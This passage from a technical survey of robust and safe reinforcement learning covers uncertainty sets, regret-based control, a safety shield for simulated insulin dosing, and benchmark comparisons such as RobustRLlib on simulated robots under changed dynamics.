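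If the opponent fixes the deviating states in advance and the decision-maker never observes them, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when each state's uncertainty set is a line segment between two points. The problem becomes tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

Mannor and colleagues tested the solvable version on a simulated shop over 100 days. The shop holds at most 20 items and serves 10 customers on an average day, but on rare rush days 20 arrive at once. It pays for unsold stock and for turning customers away. In 100,000 simulated runs for each of three rush probabilities, a policy designed for about the expected number of rushes earned nearly as much as the optimal policy for the true rush probability. Policies designed for no rushes or for a rush every day earned less. In this test, rushes were independent from day to day and the shop could recognise them. Under the normal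 demand model, 20 or more customers arrive about once in 290 days.

Counting small and large deviations equally makes little sense if small ones are common and large ones rare. Mannor and colleagues therefore also let the opponent use fractions of a deviation. With a total of 5 deviations, the opponent could raise the robot's slip probability from 0.01 to 0.011 at every step, which again gives 0.55 expected slips. The program must then divide the remaining allowance into small units, so its answer is approximate.

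### Shared factors

The transition probabilities in different states often have common causes. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, study r-rectangular sets, whose next-state distributions are mixtures of $r$ shared factors:

$$P_{sa}=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{sa}\,w_i.$$

The mixing weights $u^i_{sa}$ are fixed and known, and the opponent changes only the factors $w_i$. For the robot, one factor might describe movement on dry floor and another movement on wet floor, with different weights in each aisle. A change in the wet-floor factor affects every aisle in proportion to the weight that factor has there.

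The problem becomes easier because the opponent varies the factors independently, which lets Goyal and Grand-Clement find an optimal robust policy in polynomial time by solving $r$ small linear programs in each round. Describing the ambiguity set with factors would not make the problem easier by itself, since any ambiguity set can be described this way with enough factors. The designer needs data to estimate the factors and their weights, and must believe that the weights will stay the same after deployment.

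Their test problem has ten states, two actions and twelve factors, and models a machine that wears out and can be repaired. They compared the factor set with an s-rectangular set. The number $\tau$ limits how far any one probability may move. They scaled rewards so that the ordinary policy earns 100 under the nominal kernel.

| | $\tau=0.05$ | $\tau=0.07$ | $\tau=0.09$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, worst case over the factor set | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 |
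| Ordinary policy, worst case over the s-rectangular set | 91.74 | 88.56 | 85.46 |
| s-rectangular robust policy, worst case over its own set | 91.90 | 89.09 | 86.62 |
| s-rectangular robust policy, nominal reward | 99.28 | 98.53 | 97.81 |

At $\tau=0.09$, the s-rectangular policy lowers nominal reward by 2.2 points and raises worst-case reward by only 1.2. The robust policy for the factor set is identical to the ordinary policy, so it loses no nominal reward.

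Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that the factor model is less conservative, but the factor and s-rectangular sets also differ in size. The factor set limits the total change in each factor to $\sqrt{10}\,\tau$. The s-rectangular set allows a total change of $\sqrt{20}\,\tau$ across a state's two actions, and the opponent can apply all of it to the action that the ordinary policy takes. The s-rectangular limit is 1.41 times as large as the factor limit, and the ordinary policy's losses are 1.46 to 1.48 times as large. Most of the difference may therefore come from the size of the sets.

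Sharing factors does not by itself make the worst case milder. For each factor, the opponent picks the distribution with the lowest expected long-run value. A given next state has the same long-run value wherever the robot came from, so the opponent would pick the same distribution in every state even if it could vary its choice. The worst case is therefore the same as the worst case over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing the factor set. In the 50-step example, a single factor that can raise the slip probability everywhere still gives 1.0 expected slips. The factor model helps if it leads the designer to choose a smaller set.

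*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines the two approaches, so that some states can share factors while others vary separately. If a set fits none of these forms, a designer can instead use the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a method of this kind by Wiesemann and colleagues runs in polynomial time but gives overly conservative policies.

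### Sets coupled over time

In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues proposed another remedy, which is to couple the opponent's choices over time, for example by limiting how fast conditions can change. If the slip probability starts at 0.01 and can rise by at most 0.0002 per step, it can't reach 0.02 before step 50. The worst case is then 0.755 expected slips, and the task is feasible.

To compute this worst case, the designer adds the current floor condition to the state. With ten levels of slipperiness, there are ten times as many states. A policy that reacts to the floor must also measure or estimate its condition. The limit suits gradual changes such as wheel wear, but it gives little protection if conditions have already changed when the run begins. On tiles, for example, the slip probability may be 0.02 from the first step.

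If conditions are unknown but stay fixed, a policy can instead learn them during use. Wang and colleagues propose a policy that uses its whole history of observations, and prove that it approaches the best possible performance as the time horizon grows. Short runs provide too little data for this. Telling a slip probability of 0.01 from one of 0.02, with a 5 per cent error rate in each direction, takes about 1,500 steps, during which the robot would slip 15 to 30 times.

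### Regret instead of worst-case cost

A worst-case objective can also be conservative because it concentrates on conditions that are bad for every policy. Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best alternative under the same conditions. Suppose the robot has a fast and a slow policy with the following costs, which combine delay and damage.

| Policy | Cost on carpet | Cost on tiles | Worst cost | Worst regret |
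|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Slow | 7 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Minimizing the worst cost selects the slow policy, whose cost is 1 lower than the fast policy's on tiles but 5 higher on carpet. Minimizing the worst regret selects the fast policy.

Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, apply this idea to linear systems with random disturbances. They compare each controller with an ideal one that knows all future disturbances, and minimize

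$$\sup_{\mathbb{P}\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}}\big[J(\phi(w),w)-J(u^o(w),w)\big].$$

Here $w$ is the sequence of disturbances, $\phi(w)$ the controller's response, $u^o(w)$ the ideal response and $J$ a quadratic cost. The ambiguity set is defined by constraints on the mean and covariance of the disturbances. Because regret is quadratic in the disturbances, expected regret depends only on these two quantities, and the problem becomes convex. For a run of 80 steps, a general-purpose solver took over 16 minutes on a laptop, while the paper's own algorithm took under 8 seconds. These methods assume that the system's dynamics are linear and known exactly, so only the disturbances can shift.

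Al Taha and Bitar acknowledge that lower regret may come with a higher worst-case cost. This makes regret a poor replacement for a safety budget. If the costs in the table measured damage and the budget were 9.5, the fast policy would exceed it on tiles. Regret is better suited to the reward, and the worst-case safety cost should have a separate limit.

### Experiments that vary the radius

Al Taha and Bitar also measured how performance depends on the radius. They simulated a simple moving system for 10 steps and estimated the covariance of its disturbances from 23 recorded runs. They computed controllers for several robust methods, with radii from 0.0001 to 10,000, and calculated each controller's expected cost under the true distribution. They repeated this 200 times with new training data.

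When the disturbances were independent over time, every robust method at first improved on the ordinary controller as the radius grew, but several got worse as it grew further. At very large radii, the controller that minimized worst-case cost over a Wasserstein ball did worse than the ordinary one. A regret controller that limits the change in variance in every direction performed best. At its best radius, its expected cost matched that of the optimal controller without foresight.

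That last result depends partly on the disturbances used in the test. As the radius grows, the worst-case covariance for this controller comes to resemble that of independent noise with equal variance at every step. The true disturbances had exactly this form, so even with a very large radius, the controller was designed for the right kind of noise.

The ranking changed when the disturbances were correlated. Al Taha and Bitar gave each method the radius that worked best under the true distribution, which a designer would not know. The Wasserstein cost controller did best in a narrow band of strong positive correlation, where costs were highest, and the regret controllers did much better elsewhere. In every trial the training and test data came from the same distribution, so the experiment tests how the controllers handle sampling error, not deployment shift.

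The sweep in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a shift. Their method, ROMBRL, fits a model of the environment to recorded data, then trains a policy while changing the model to minimize the policy's reward. The radius limits the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the changed model and the fitted one.

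In one experiment, the best radius for the uncertainty set grew with the size of the shift. A simulated one-legged robot was trained with radii of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, then tested with random noise added to its movements. When the noise was 5 per cent of each movement, a small radius was enough. At 20 per cent, a radius of 1 gave poor results, and raising it to 20 or 50 restored performance.

These radii are much larger than the 0.044 that doubled the robot's contact rate. For a normal distribution in one dimension, a divergence of 10 corresponds to moving the mean by about 4.5 standard deviations. The simulated robot's dynamics are deterministic, though, so a well-fitted model has very small standard deviations, and even a slight physical change can produce a large divergence.

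For their main comparison, Chen and colleagues fixed the radius at 10 and averaged scores over nine tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Without noise, ROMBRL scored 92.8 and the best non-robust method 95.9. With 5 per cent noise, the scores were 93.4 and 85.3. This suggests that robustness lowers the score by about 3 points in unchanged conditions and raises it by about 8 under noise, although the two methods differ in more than their robustness. Like the other experiments in this section, this comparison measured reward or a general control cost and imposed no safety budget.

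### When lost reward is a fair price

Conservative policies sacrifice performance, but this may be worthwhile if the harm they prevent is severe or irreversible. Suppose the robot delivers 100 parcels per run at the highest speed the nominal model allows, and 50 at the speed that is safe in the worst case. On carpet, the slower speed reduces expected slips from 0.8 to 0.4, so the robot delivers 125 fewer parcels for each slip avoided. On tiles, it reduces them from 1.6 to 0.8, or 62.5 fewer parcels for each slip avoided.

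This trade-off is not worthwhile if a slip only dents a box. If one slip in a thousand permanently injures someone, avoiding one injury means delivering 125,000 fewer parcels on carpet or 62,500 fewer on tiles, and many owners would accept that. The owner can make up lost deliveries later with a second robot, but cannot undo the injury. Caution is also easier to reverse, because the designer can reduce the radius and let the robot speed up if months of measurements show that the floor has not changed.

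The argument is weaker if refusing a task moves the risk elsewhere. When the designer declares a delivery infeasible for the robot, a person with a forklift may do it instead, and may also have an accident. A fair comparison would therefore use the accident rate of forklift deliveries as the baseline, rather than zero.

Optimizing reward for the worst case makes a policy more cautious without making it safer, because safety depends only on the worst case for cost. The designer can instead maximize reward under the nominal kernel and apply the ambiguity set to the cost alone. The robot then still slows down for slippery floors, but it no longer plans its routes for heavy loads that would only delay its deliveries.

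## Simulation experiments that count safety violations under changed dynamics

Researchers test whether a policy stays within a safety budget after a shift by training it in one simulator, changing the simulator's physics, and running the policy without further learning. They count how often its average cost stays within the budget. Violations in a simulator harm nobody, and the researchers know exactly what they changed.

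### Standard safe policies on unseen virtual patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measures how much less safe ordinary policies become under distribution shift. Its simulator models how the blood glucose of people with diabetes responds to insulin and food. The policy recommends insulin doses and meals, which the simulated patient may reject. Patients differ in insulin sensitivity and other properties that the policy cannot observe.

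The study covers eight standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms, three forms of diabetes treatment and three age groups. It trained each policy on one virtual patient and then tested it on nine others without retraining. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. The second measure was a risk index, which rises when glucose is too low or too high.

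Seven of the eight algorithms met both of the study's safety targets (a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5) on the training patient, but all seven missed both on the unseen patients. Their average time in range fell from about 86 to 75 per cent, which adds roughly two and a half hours a day outside the safe range. The eighth algorithm was already far below the time-in-range target on its training patient, at 37 per cent.

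Training on one patient makes a large loss likely, because one patient's data contain no information about how patients vary. Kwon and colleagues chose this design because data on individual patients are scarce. They also used longer runs in testing, seven simulated days instead of the one used in training. If they scored the training patient over single days, some of the loss comes from the longer runs.

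None of the eight algorithms uses an ambiguity set, domain randomization or an adversary to make training robust. Each enforces the budget only for the patient it learns from. The study therefore measures how much standard safe training degrades under a shift, but not how much of that degradation robust training would have prevented.

### A shield that checks actions during use

The remedy that Kwon and colleagues tested leaves the policy unchanged. They added a shield, a program that checks each recommendation before it reaches the patient:

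1. If glucose is below 60, the shield orders fast-acting carbohydrates and blocks all insulin.
2. If glucose is 80 or higher, the shield takes the insulin doses that the policy is most likely to recommend and pairs each with every possible meal size.
3. A neural network predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours or less for each pair. The network adapts to a new patient by fitting a weighted sum of learned glucose curves to that patient's recent readings.
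4. The shield makes a pair less likely if its predicted glucose drops below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which is somewhat stricter than 180.

The lower threshold leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the network overestimates glucose by more than 10 with probability at most $\alpha$, any action the shield permits keeps glucose at or above 70 over the prediction period with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This condition has to hold for the new patient, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about the shift. In practice the protection is also weaker than the theorem implies, because the shield only makes risky actions less likely. It also stops predicting when glucose is between 60 and 80, where small errors had triggered repeated and unnecessary corrections.

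The shield increased time in range most, by about 14 percentage points, for two algorithms treating type 2 patients with insulin pumps. The average gain across the seven usable algorithms and all three forms of treatment was about 6 points, a little over half of what the policies had lost. This comparison is rough because the unshielded averages differ slightly between the two sets of results. Under three of the algorithms, the shield made glucose vary more in type 2 patients without pumps. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food that pushed it up again.

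An ambiguity set requires the designer to judge before deployment how patients might differ, whereas this shield learns from the new patient's own readings. The shield cannot account for events that those readings do not yet reflect, and Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate its forecasts. A designer could put a shield around a robustly trained policy, but the study did not test this combination.

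### Robust training on simulated robots

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU, their method of weighting sampled transition models by risk, on five tasks. One task is to swing up a pole on a moving cart. The other four are to make a two-legged robot walk, make it run, and do the same with a four-legged robot. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. A step counts as a violation if the cart leaves its permitted stretch of track, a joint of the two-legged robot moves too fast, or a joint of the four-legged robot bends too far. The safety budget allows an average of 100 violations per episode, or a tenth of the steps.

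Each method produced five policies per task, which differed only in their random seeds. One physical parameter per robot was then altered. Relative to the original values, the pole's length ranged from 75 to 125 per cent, the two-legged robot's torso length from a third to five thirds, and the four-legged robot's torso density from half to one and a half times. Each policy was run ten times in each altered simulator to determine whether it was within its budget.

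*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) repeats the design with a method that searches for the worst transitions instead of sampling them. The table combines results from both papers and gives average reward and cost relative to standard safe training under the same altered physics.

| Training method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
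|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, a different parameter from the one tested | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU, risk-neutral version | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training, 5% intervention | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
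| Adversarial training, 10% intervention | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The standard method's policies stayed within budget 97 per cent of the time during training in the unaltered simulator, but only 51 per cent of the time under altered physics. Part of this drop is due to how Queeney and Benosman set up the tasks. They compared four levels of strictness for each cost rule and, where they could, chose the strictest at which the standard algorithm still earned as much reward as an algorithm with no budget. With a more lenient rule, the standard policies would probably have stayed within budget more often under altered physics.

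Each percentage comes from 25 trained policies, so a gap as small as 80 against 82 is weak evidence of a real difference. Queeney and colleagues found that their own method's 87 per cent was significantly higher than every lower figure for which they reported a comparison, including RAMU's 80 and adversarial training's 82, but not significantly different from 88.

### Perturbed transitions and the weight on the worst

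RAMU computes costs at perturbed next states instead of the observed one and gives extra weight to the highest costs. Its risk-neutral version keeps the perturbations but takes a plain average. This version accounts for 23 of the 29 percentage points by which RAMU improves on standard training, and the extra weight adds the other 6. The weighting contributes a larger share of the reduction in average cost, which falls by 33 per cent with perturbation alone and by 49 per cent with both.

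A plain average of the cost over perturbed states can make a policy more cautious because the cost jumps at the limit. Suppose a leg joint is one degree inside its permitted range. The observed state has zero cost, but some of the perturbed states lie outside the range and have a cost of 1, so the average is above zero. A policy trained on such averages learns to stay away from the limit. This probably explains the 23 points, though the experiment did not isolate it. If so, most of RAMU's gain in this count does not depend on the worst-case weighting that its robustness theorem is about.

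Queeney and Benosman also compared four average perturbation sizes, from 5 to 20 per cent, on the two running tasks. Larger perturbations kept more policies within budget but lowered their reward. They chose 10 per cent because it gave strong safety without a meaningful loss of reward. However, they compared the sizes under the same altered physics that they used for the final results. A designer who has to choose before deployment does not have that information, so RAMU's 80 per cent may be somewhat higher than it would be in practice.

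### Randomizing the wrong parameter

The two rows for domain randomization differ only in what the designer knew. In the first version, training covered the middle half of the test range. For example, the pole's length varied by up to 12.5 per cent in training and 25 per cent in testing. This version gave the highest reward of any method and kept 76 per cent of policies within budget. But in both running tasks, its policies did not reliably stay within budget when the tested parameter was outside the training range.

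In the second version, training varied the pole's mass instead of its length, and contact friction instead of the robots' torsos. Although the policies were trained in many different simulators, only 55 per cent were within budget in the tests, and their average cost was slightly higher than with standard training. On the cart task, they exceeded the budget in more tests than the standard policies did.

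Randomizing a warehouse robot's load in training therefore gives little reason to expect protection against slippery tiles. RAMU was trained without information about which parameter would change, and it still did better on average than both versions of randomization. It perturbs the movement directly, so its perturbations can overlap with the effects of a longer pole or a heavier torso even though it models neither.

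### Searching for the worst transitions

Queeney and colleagues define their ambiguity set by optimal transport, which generalizes the Wasserstein distance to other ways of pricing a move between outcomes. Their theorem turns the search for a worst distribution into a search for a worst shift of each observed next state:

$$\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[V(s')\big]=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat p_{s,a}}\big[V(g(\hat s'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat p_{s,a}}\big[d(\hat s',g(\hat s'))\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

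Here $V$ is the expected future cost, $\hat s'$ is the next state observed in training, $g$ is a function that moves it to a worse state, and $d$ is the transport cost of that move. The equality holds if mild continuity conditions are met and a worst-case transport plan exists. This formulation is useful for simulators like these because their dynamics are deterministic, so a Kullback-Leibler ball would contain only the nominal kernel.

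In training, one small neural network learns the function $g$ for cost and another learns it for reward, because the worst kernel for each can differ. The size of a perturbation is measured as the squared percentage change in each coordinate of the robot's movement, averaged over the coordinates. With a typical change of 2 per cent, if the robot moved 50 centimetres forward, the cost critic is trained as if the robot had moved 49 or 51, whichever leads to higher future cost.

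The transport method's perturbations are about a fifth the size of RAMU's, yet more of its policies stayed within the safety budget. RAMU draws its perturbations at random, and most of them do little harm. The transport method perturbs every transition in a harmful direction, and these small perturbations add up over a run. Ranking the methods by perturbation size would therefore give the wrong order.

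Adversarial training at the higher intensity did as well in the safety count. Here a second agent takes over the robot's action 10 per cent of the time and tries to raise the cost. Its policies were the only robust ones that earned less reward than standard safe training under altered physics. On the four-legged tasks they had almost no cost in testing but the highest cost of any method during training, because the adversary pushed the simulated robot into actual violations, which would be accidents on a physical robot. The transport method uses hypothetical bad transitions only when it updates its critics, so data collection stays as safe as in standard training.

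Queeney and colleagues also replaced the base algorithm with a Lagrangian one. With this algorithm, standard training kept 62 per cent of policies within budget, and the transport method kept 92 per cent. Changing the base algorithm alone moved the figure for standard training by 11 percentage points, more than the 7-point gap between RAMU and the transport method.

The transport method's policies usually earned less reward than standard ones in the unaltered simulator, as expected of more cautious policies. They still exceeded the budget in 13 per cent of the tests. This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers only kernels in the ambiguity set. Changing a torso to a third of its length could easily alter the robot's movements by more than 2 per cent. The count does not show whether a violation came from a shift outside the set or from one inside it for which the neural networks failed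 to find the worst case.

### The worst of a few altered simulators

An earlier experiment, in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020), used a much more literal ambiguity set. The researchers first trained standard safe policies on ten tasks of the same family and confirmed that the policies met their limits. When the researchers altered the physics, the policies exceeded those limits, generally by more as the changes grew larger.

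Robust training uses three altered versions of each simulator, for example with three different pole masses. The robot acts only in the original. At every step, the program computes where the same action would have led in each altered version, and the cost critic learns from the next state with the highest expected future cost. The reward critic can likewise learn from the next state with the lowest expected future reward. The tests covered six tasks, with five seeds and nine or ten new values of the altered parameter.

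Mankowitz and colleagues measured overshoot, the amount by which a policy's average cost exceeds the limit, or zero if the cost stays within the limit. They ran each of the four variants in the table with two base algorithms.

| Worst case applied to | Average overshoot, first algorithm | Average overshoot, second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 0.11 | 0.12 |
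| Reward and cost | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training for the worst case in reward alone barely improved safety. Training for the worst case in both reward and safety also gave the highest reward under altered physics, 734 and 752 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 673 and 599 for standard training. Considering the worst case for reward helped here because the tests included the kind of change the policies were trained to handle.

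Robust training roughly halved the violations, but the remaining average overshoot of 0.10 is still large compared with the limits in the cart and two-legged tasks, which were 0.115 and 0.1. In one two-legged task with altered thigh lengths, however, the robust policies kept their cost so far below the limit that Mankowitz and colleagues warn of overly conservative solutions.

The method also needs more from the simulator than RAMU or the transport method does. It has to compute the next state under several versions of the physics from every state the robot visits, which is impossible when the training data come from a physical robot. The three training values and the test values are for the same parameter, so the experiment resembles the favourable version of domain randomization, in which the designer knows what will change.

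### How the choice of shifts affects the count

In all of these experiments, the method's designers also chose the shifts, and the percentages depend on that choice. Suppose a policy stays within budget as long as the pole's length changes by no more than 20 per cent. If the tests are spread evenly over changes of up to 25 per cent in either direction, the policy passes 80 per cent of them. If the tests extend to changes of 50 per cent, it passes 40 per cent. A figure such as 87 per cent is useful for comparing methods under the same tests, but it is not the probability that a policy will be safe in use.

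The robot experiments also changed one parameter at a time, whereas several may change together in a real building. Suppose a heavier load and worn wheels each raise the warehouse robot's contact probability from 0.1 to 0.16. The policy stays within its budget of 0.2 in both tests. With both changes at once, the probability is 0.22 if their effects add up, which is over the budget, and it may be higher if worn wheels grip less well under a heavy load. The diabetes simulator is more realistic in this respect, because its patients differ in several properties at once.

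*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests policies on simulated carts, quadrotor drones and small navigating robots with noisy observations, disturbed actions or altered dynamics. The method computes values at several levels of perturbation and trains a network to set the weight of each combination of levels. A combination's weight need not equal the sum of its parts' weights, so two disturbances together can count for more than the sum of their separate effects. Wan and colleagues report better safety and control with the method than existing safe algorithms achieve without it. But at least one test uses a shift of the same form as the training perturbations. Training adds normally distributed noise to states, and the observation test adds normally distributed noise to what the policy observes.

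*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any moment instead of the total. On a simulated running robot, the robust policy stayed under its limit in altered dynamics and earned more reward than the comparison methods. The perturbation was smaller in the test (1.5) than in training (2.0), so the experiment provides little evidence about larger or different disturbances.

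Testing many methods on the same set of shifts would remove some of this freedom. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, includes RAMU among its robust safe methods and can disturb observations, actions, dynamics, rewards, costs and timing.

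## Benchmarks that compare many robust methods on the same shifts

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Gymnasium* that the one-off environments researchers often use to test robust methods can be narrow or over-fitted to the proposed algorithm. For example, the 9.8-fold gain that Cui and colleagues report for DR-SAC is their best result across tasks and disturbances they chose themselves. A shared benchmark tests many methods on the same shifts, but someone still has to choose the shifts and tune every algorithm, and both affect the ranking.

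### The RobustRLlib comparison

*RobustRLlib* contains 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones. Its main comparison covers 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle-control tasks. It uses 220 altered settings, half for online algorithms, which learn by acting in the simulator, and half for offline algorithms, which learn from about a million recorded transitions per task. Another 44 settings test one kind of shift at a time, and nine more include combinations of shifts, for a total of 273.

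The developers trained every algorithm with five random seeds, then froze each policy and ran it for 20 episodes in every setting. On the walking tasks, they changed gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 10 per cent at the mildest of four levels and by 40 per cent at the strongest. They scaled rewards so that 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert or another reference policy.

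On average, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points more than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the strongest. Scores in both groups fell as the shifts grew, which by itself narrows the gap. If scores of 60 and 50 both halve, for example, a lead of 10 points becomes 5. The training ranges probably also narrowed the gap. On the walking tasks, domain randomization varied the tested parameters by up to 10 per cent in training, so the mildest level was at the edge of its training range and the other three were outside it.

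The average also mixes the effect of robust training with the choice of base algorithm, the ordinary algorithm that a robust method builds on. The table separates the two. The first column of gains compares each robust algorithm with its own base. Its 95 per cent intervals reflect variation between seeds but not the choice of tasks. The second column compares the whole family with the average of the six standard algorithms.

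| Family | What it adds in training | Gain over own base | Gain over the standard average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning | An adversary that alters observations, or rewritten experience | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, changed simulator | Random physics, or an adversary that applies forces | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning | An adversary that alters observations, smoothing, or a worst-case update | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
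| Offline, changed data | Rewritten transitions, or an adversarial model | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated futures | Next states from learned models | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The library includes the base algorithm for only ten of the fourteen robust algorithms. Those ten score about 4 points higher than their bases on average, roughly half of what all fourteen gain over the standard average. The last row is the clearest example, because all three of its algorithms build on implicit Q-learning (IQL), an ordinary offline algorithm that already scores 7.3 points above the standard average.

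The offline gains over the base are small, and two of the three intervals include zero. The developers suggest that the fixed datasets may not cover the tested shifts, and that offline algorithms already update cautiously to avoid overestimating rewards. The online gains may be slightly larger than robust training alone would produce, because the two algorithms with an observation adversary trained for about 5 million steps, while their base algorithm trained for 2 million.

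### Methods that optimize over an ambiguity set

Most of the 17 robust algorithms rely on domain randomization, adversaries, smoothing or altered data, and do not solve a distributionally robust problem.

The algorithms RFQI, RAMU and ROMBRL are much closer to the robust problem. RFQI (robust fitted Q-iteration) learns from recorded data and computes the worst case over a total variation ball around the observed transitions. RAMU uses a risk measure equivalent to a worst case over reweighted models, but it was not part of the main comparison. ROMBRL was included, but its gain is available only as part of the 2.5-point average for generated futures.

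Neither of the other two algorithms in that average optimizes for worst-case reward. One samples futures from a single learned model. The other compares futures from three models and trains on the one that most exceeds the critic's estimate, although *RobustRLlib* describes this as worst-case selection. A fourth candidate, RAMBO, lets an adversary alter a learned model while a second term keeps the model close to the data. But on the two-legged walking task, the developers set the adversary's weight to zero, so RAMBO does not train against a worst case there.

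The benchmark plots RFQI's scores in charts but does not list its gain separately. An estimate is possible from the table if each algorithm in a family counts equally:

1. The algorithm with an offline observation adversary scores 3.8 points above IQL, and IQL scores 7.3 above the standard average. Together that makes 11.1.
2. This algorithm belongs to a family of three, with RFQI and a smoothing method called RORL. The family averages 2.9 points above the standard average, so its three gains add up to 8.7.
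3. Subtracting 11.1 leaves −2.4 for RFQI and RORL together, so at least one of them scored below the average standard algorithm.

The developers call RORL their strongest offline robust algorithm. If RORL also reached at least 11.1 in this comparison, RFQI scored at least 13.5 points below the standard average.

A low score for RFQI would not show that optimizing over an ambiguity set is harmful. RFQI builds on fitted Q-iteration, which the library does not include as a separate algorithm, so the library cannot be used to compare the two. Cui and colleagues describe fitted Q-iteration as very sensitive to errors in its value estimates and poorly suited to tasks with many action dimensions. One of the six offline tasks, opening a door with a robotic hand, has 28 action dimensions.

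RFQI's ambiguity sets are also large, with a radius of 0.3 on four tasks and 0.5 on the other two. If the simulator is deterministic and the opponent can send the agent to a state with zero value, a radius of 0.3 has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.69. This shortens the planning horizon from about 100 steps to about three. A smaller radius might have produced a better policy, but the comparison tested only one radius per task.

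The average advantage of robust algorithms is therefore mainly evidence that adversaries, randomization and learned models help. It provides little evidence about the ambiguity sets for which the mathematical guarantees hold.

### Target shifts and combined shifts

Results from the 44 single-shift settings only partly support the expectation that each method does best against the shift it was built for. Each setting disturbs a simulated one-legged hopping robot's observations, actions, physics or timing, or its reward signal during training.

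Soft actor-critic with domain randomization, which is designed for changes in physics, did best among online algorithms under those changes and also when commands arrived late. (The benchmark calls it DR-SAC, but it is unrelated to Cui and colleagues' method of the same name, which the library does not include.) ATLA-SA, built for altered observations, did best against them and also against altered actions. Part of its strength may come from a policy with a memory of the last 100 steps, which can help it detect a persistent disturbance. Among offline algorithms, the best performer depended on the kind of shift.

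The developers then tested ATLA-SA and RORL, their strongest online and offline algorithms, under several shifts at once. They based the combinations on ranges used in two earlier robotics projects. For the hopping robot, they changed friction, mass and motor strength, and added occasional pushes, motor noise and a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds. For the second task, in which a robot arm pushes an object, they also added sensor noise and moved the goal 25 centimetres from its usual place.

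Each combination lowered scores more than any of its parts did alone, and both algorithms scored less than half of what they had in the unaltered task. On the hopping robot, the delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, and the changes in physics alone reduced it by even more. The pushing result is harder to interpret because its ranges are extreme. For instance, the mass of the arm's links varied from 3 per cent to 32 times the original. The hopping robot's mass varied only from 81 to 117 per cent of the original, so its result is more relevant to ordinary differences between a simulator and a robot.

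The most damaging shift depends on the task. The developers also tested a model, trained without robust methods, that controls a two-armed robot from camera images. It kept 95 per cent of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33 per cent under the strongest image blur.

### Performance and safety on the drawer task

All these scores measure reward or task performance. *RobustRLlib* measures a safety cost on one task, in which a simulated robot arm opens a drawer. An episode succeeds if the drawer opens more than 30 centimetres, and is safe if the total cost of straining the joints' limits stays within a budget of 20. The developers trained three seeds per method and ran 128 episodes in each of fourteen conditions outside the training ranges, such as greater handle friction or a longer delay.

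Ordinary training with domain randomization succeeded in 99.6 per cent of episodes, but no episode stayed within the joint-limit budget. SPiDR, which adds a penalty to the cost where randomized simulators disagree about the next state, succeeded equally often and stayed within the budget in 84 per cent of episodes.

Only SPiDR and RAMU had a safety budget in training, so the 0 per cent for domain randomization does not show that it fails to make a safe policy robust. The comparison included neither an algorithm with a budget but no robust training nor one with a budget and plain domain randomization, so we can't tell how much of the 84 per cent comes from SPiDR's penalty and how much from having a budget. Queeney and Benosman's experiments did include standard safe training as a baseline.

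The 84 per cent also uses a stricter criterion than SPiDR's own budget, which limits only the average cost.

Laixi Shi is an author of both SPiDR and the benchmark. SPiDR ran with its own developers' solver, whereas the benchmark's developers adapted RAMU to a different kind of base algorithm from the one it was designed for. This could unintentionally favour SPiDR. However, Shi also worked on the method behind the rewritten transitions, and that method did not improve on its base algorithm offline.

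In a second task, a walking humanoid counted as safe if it stayed upright for 20 seconds with delayed commands. The two policies with the highest performance scores kept it upright that long in only about a quarter of episodes.

### Robust-Gymnasium and RRLS

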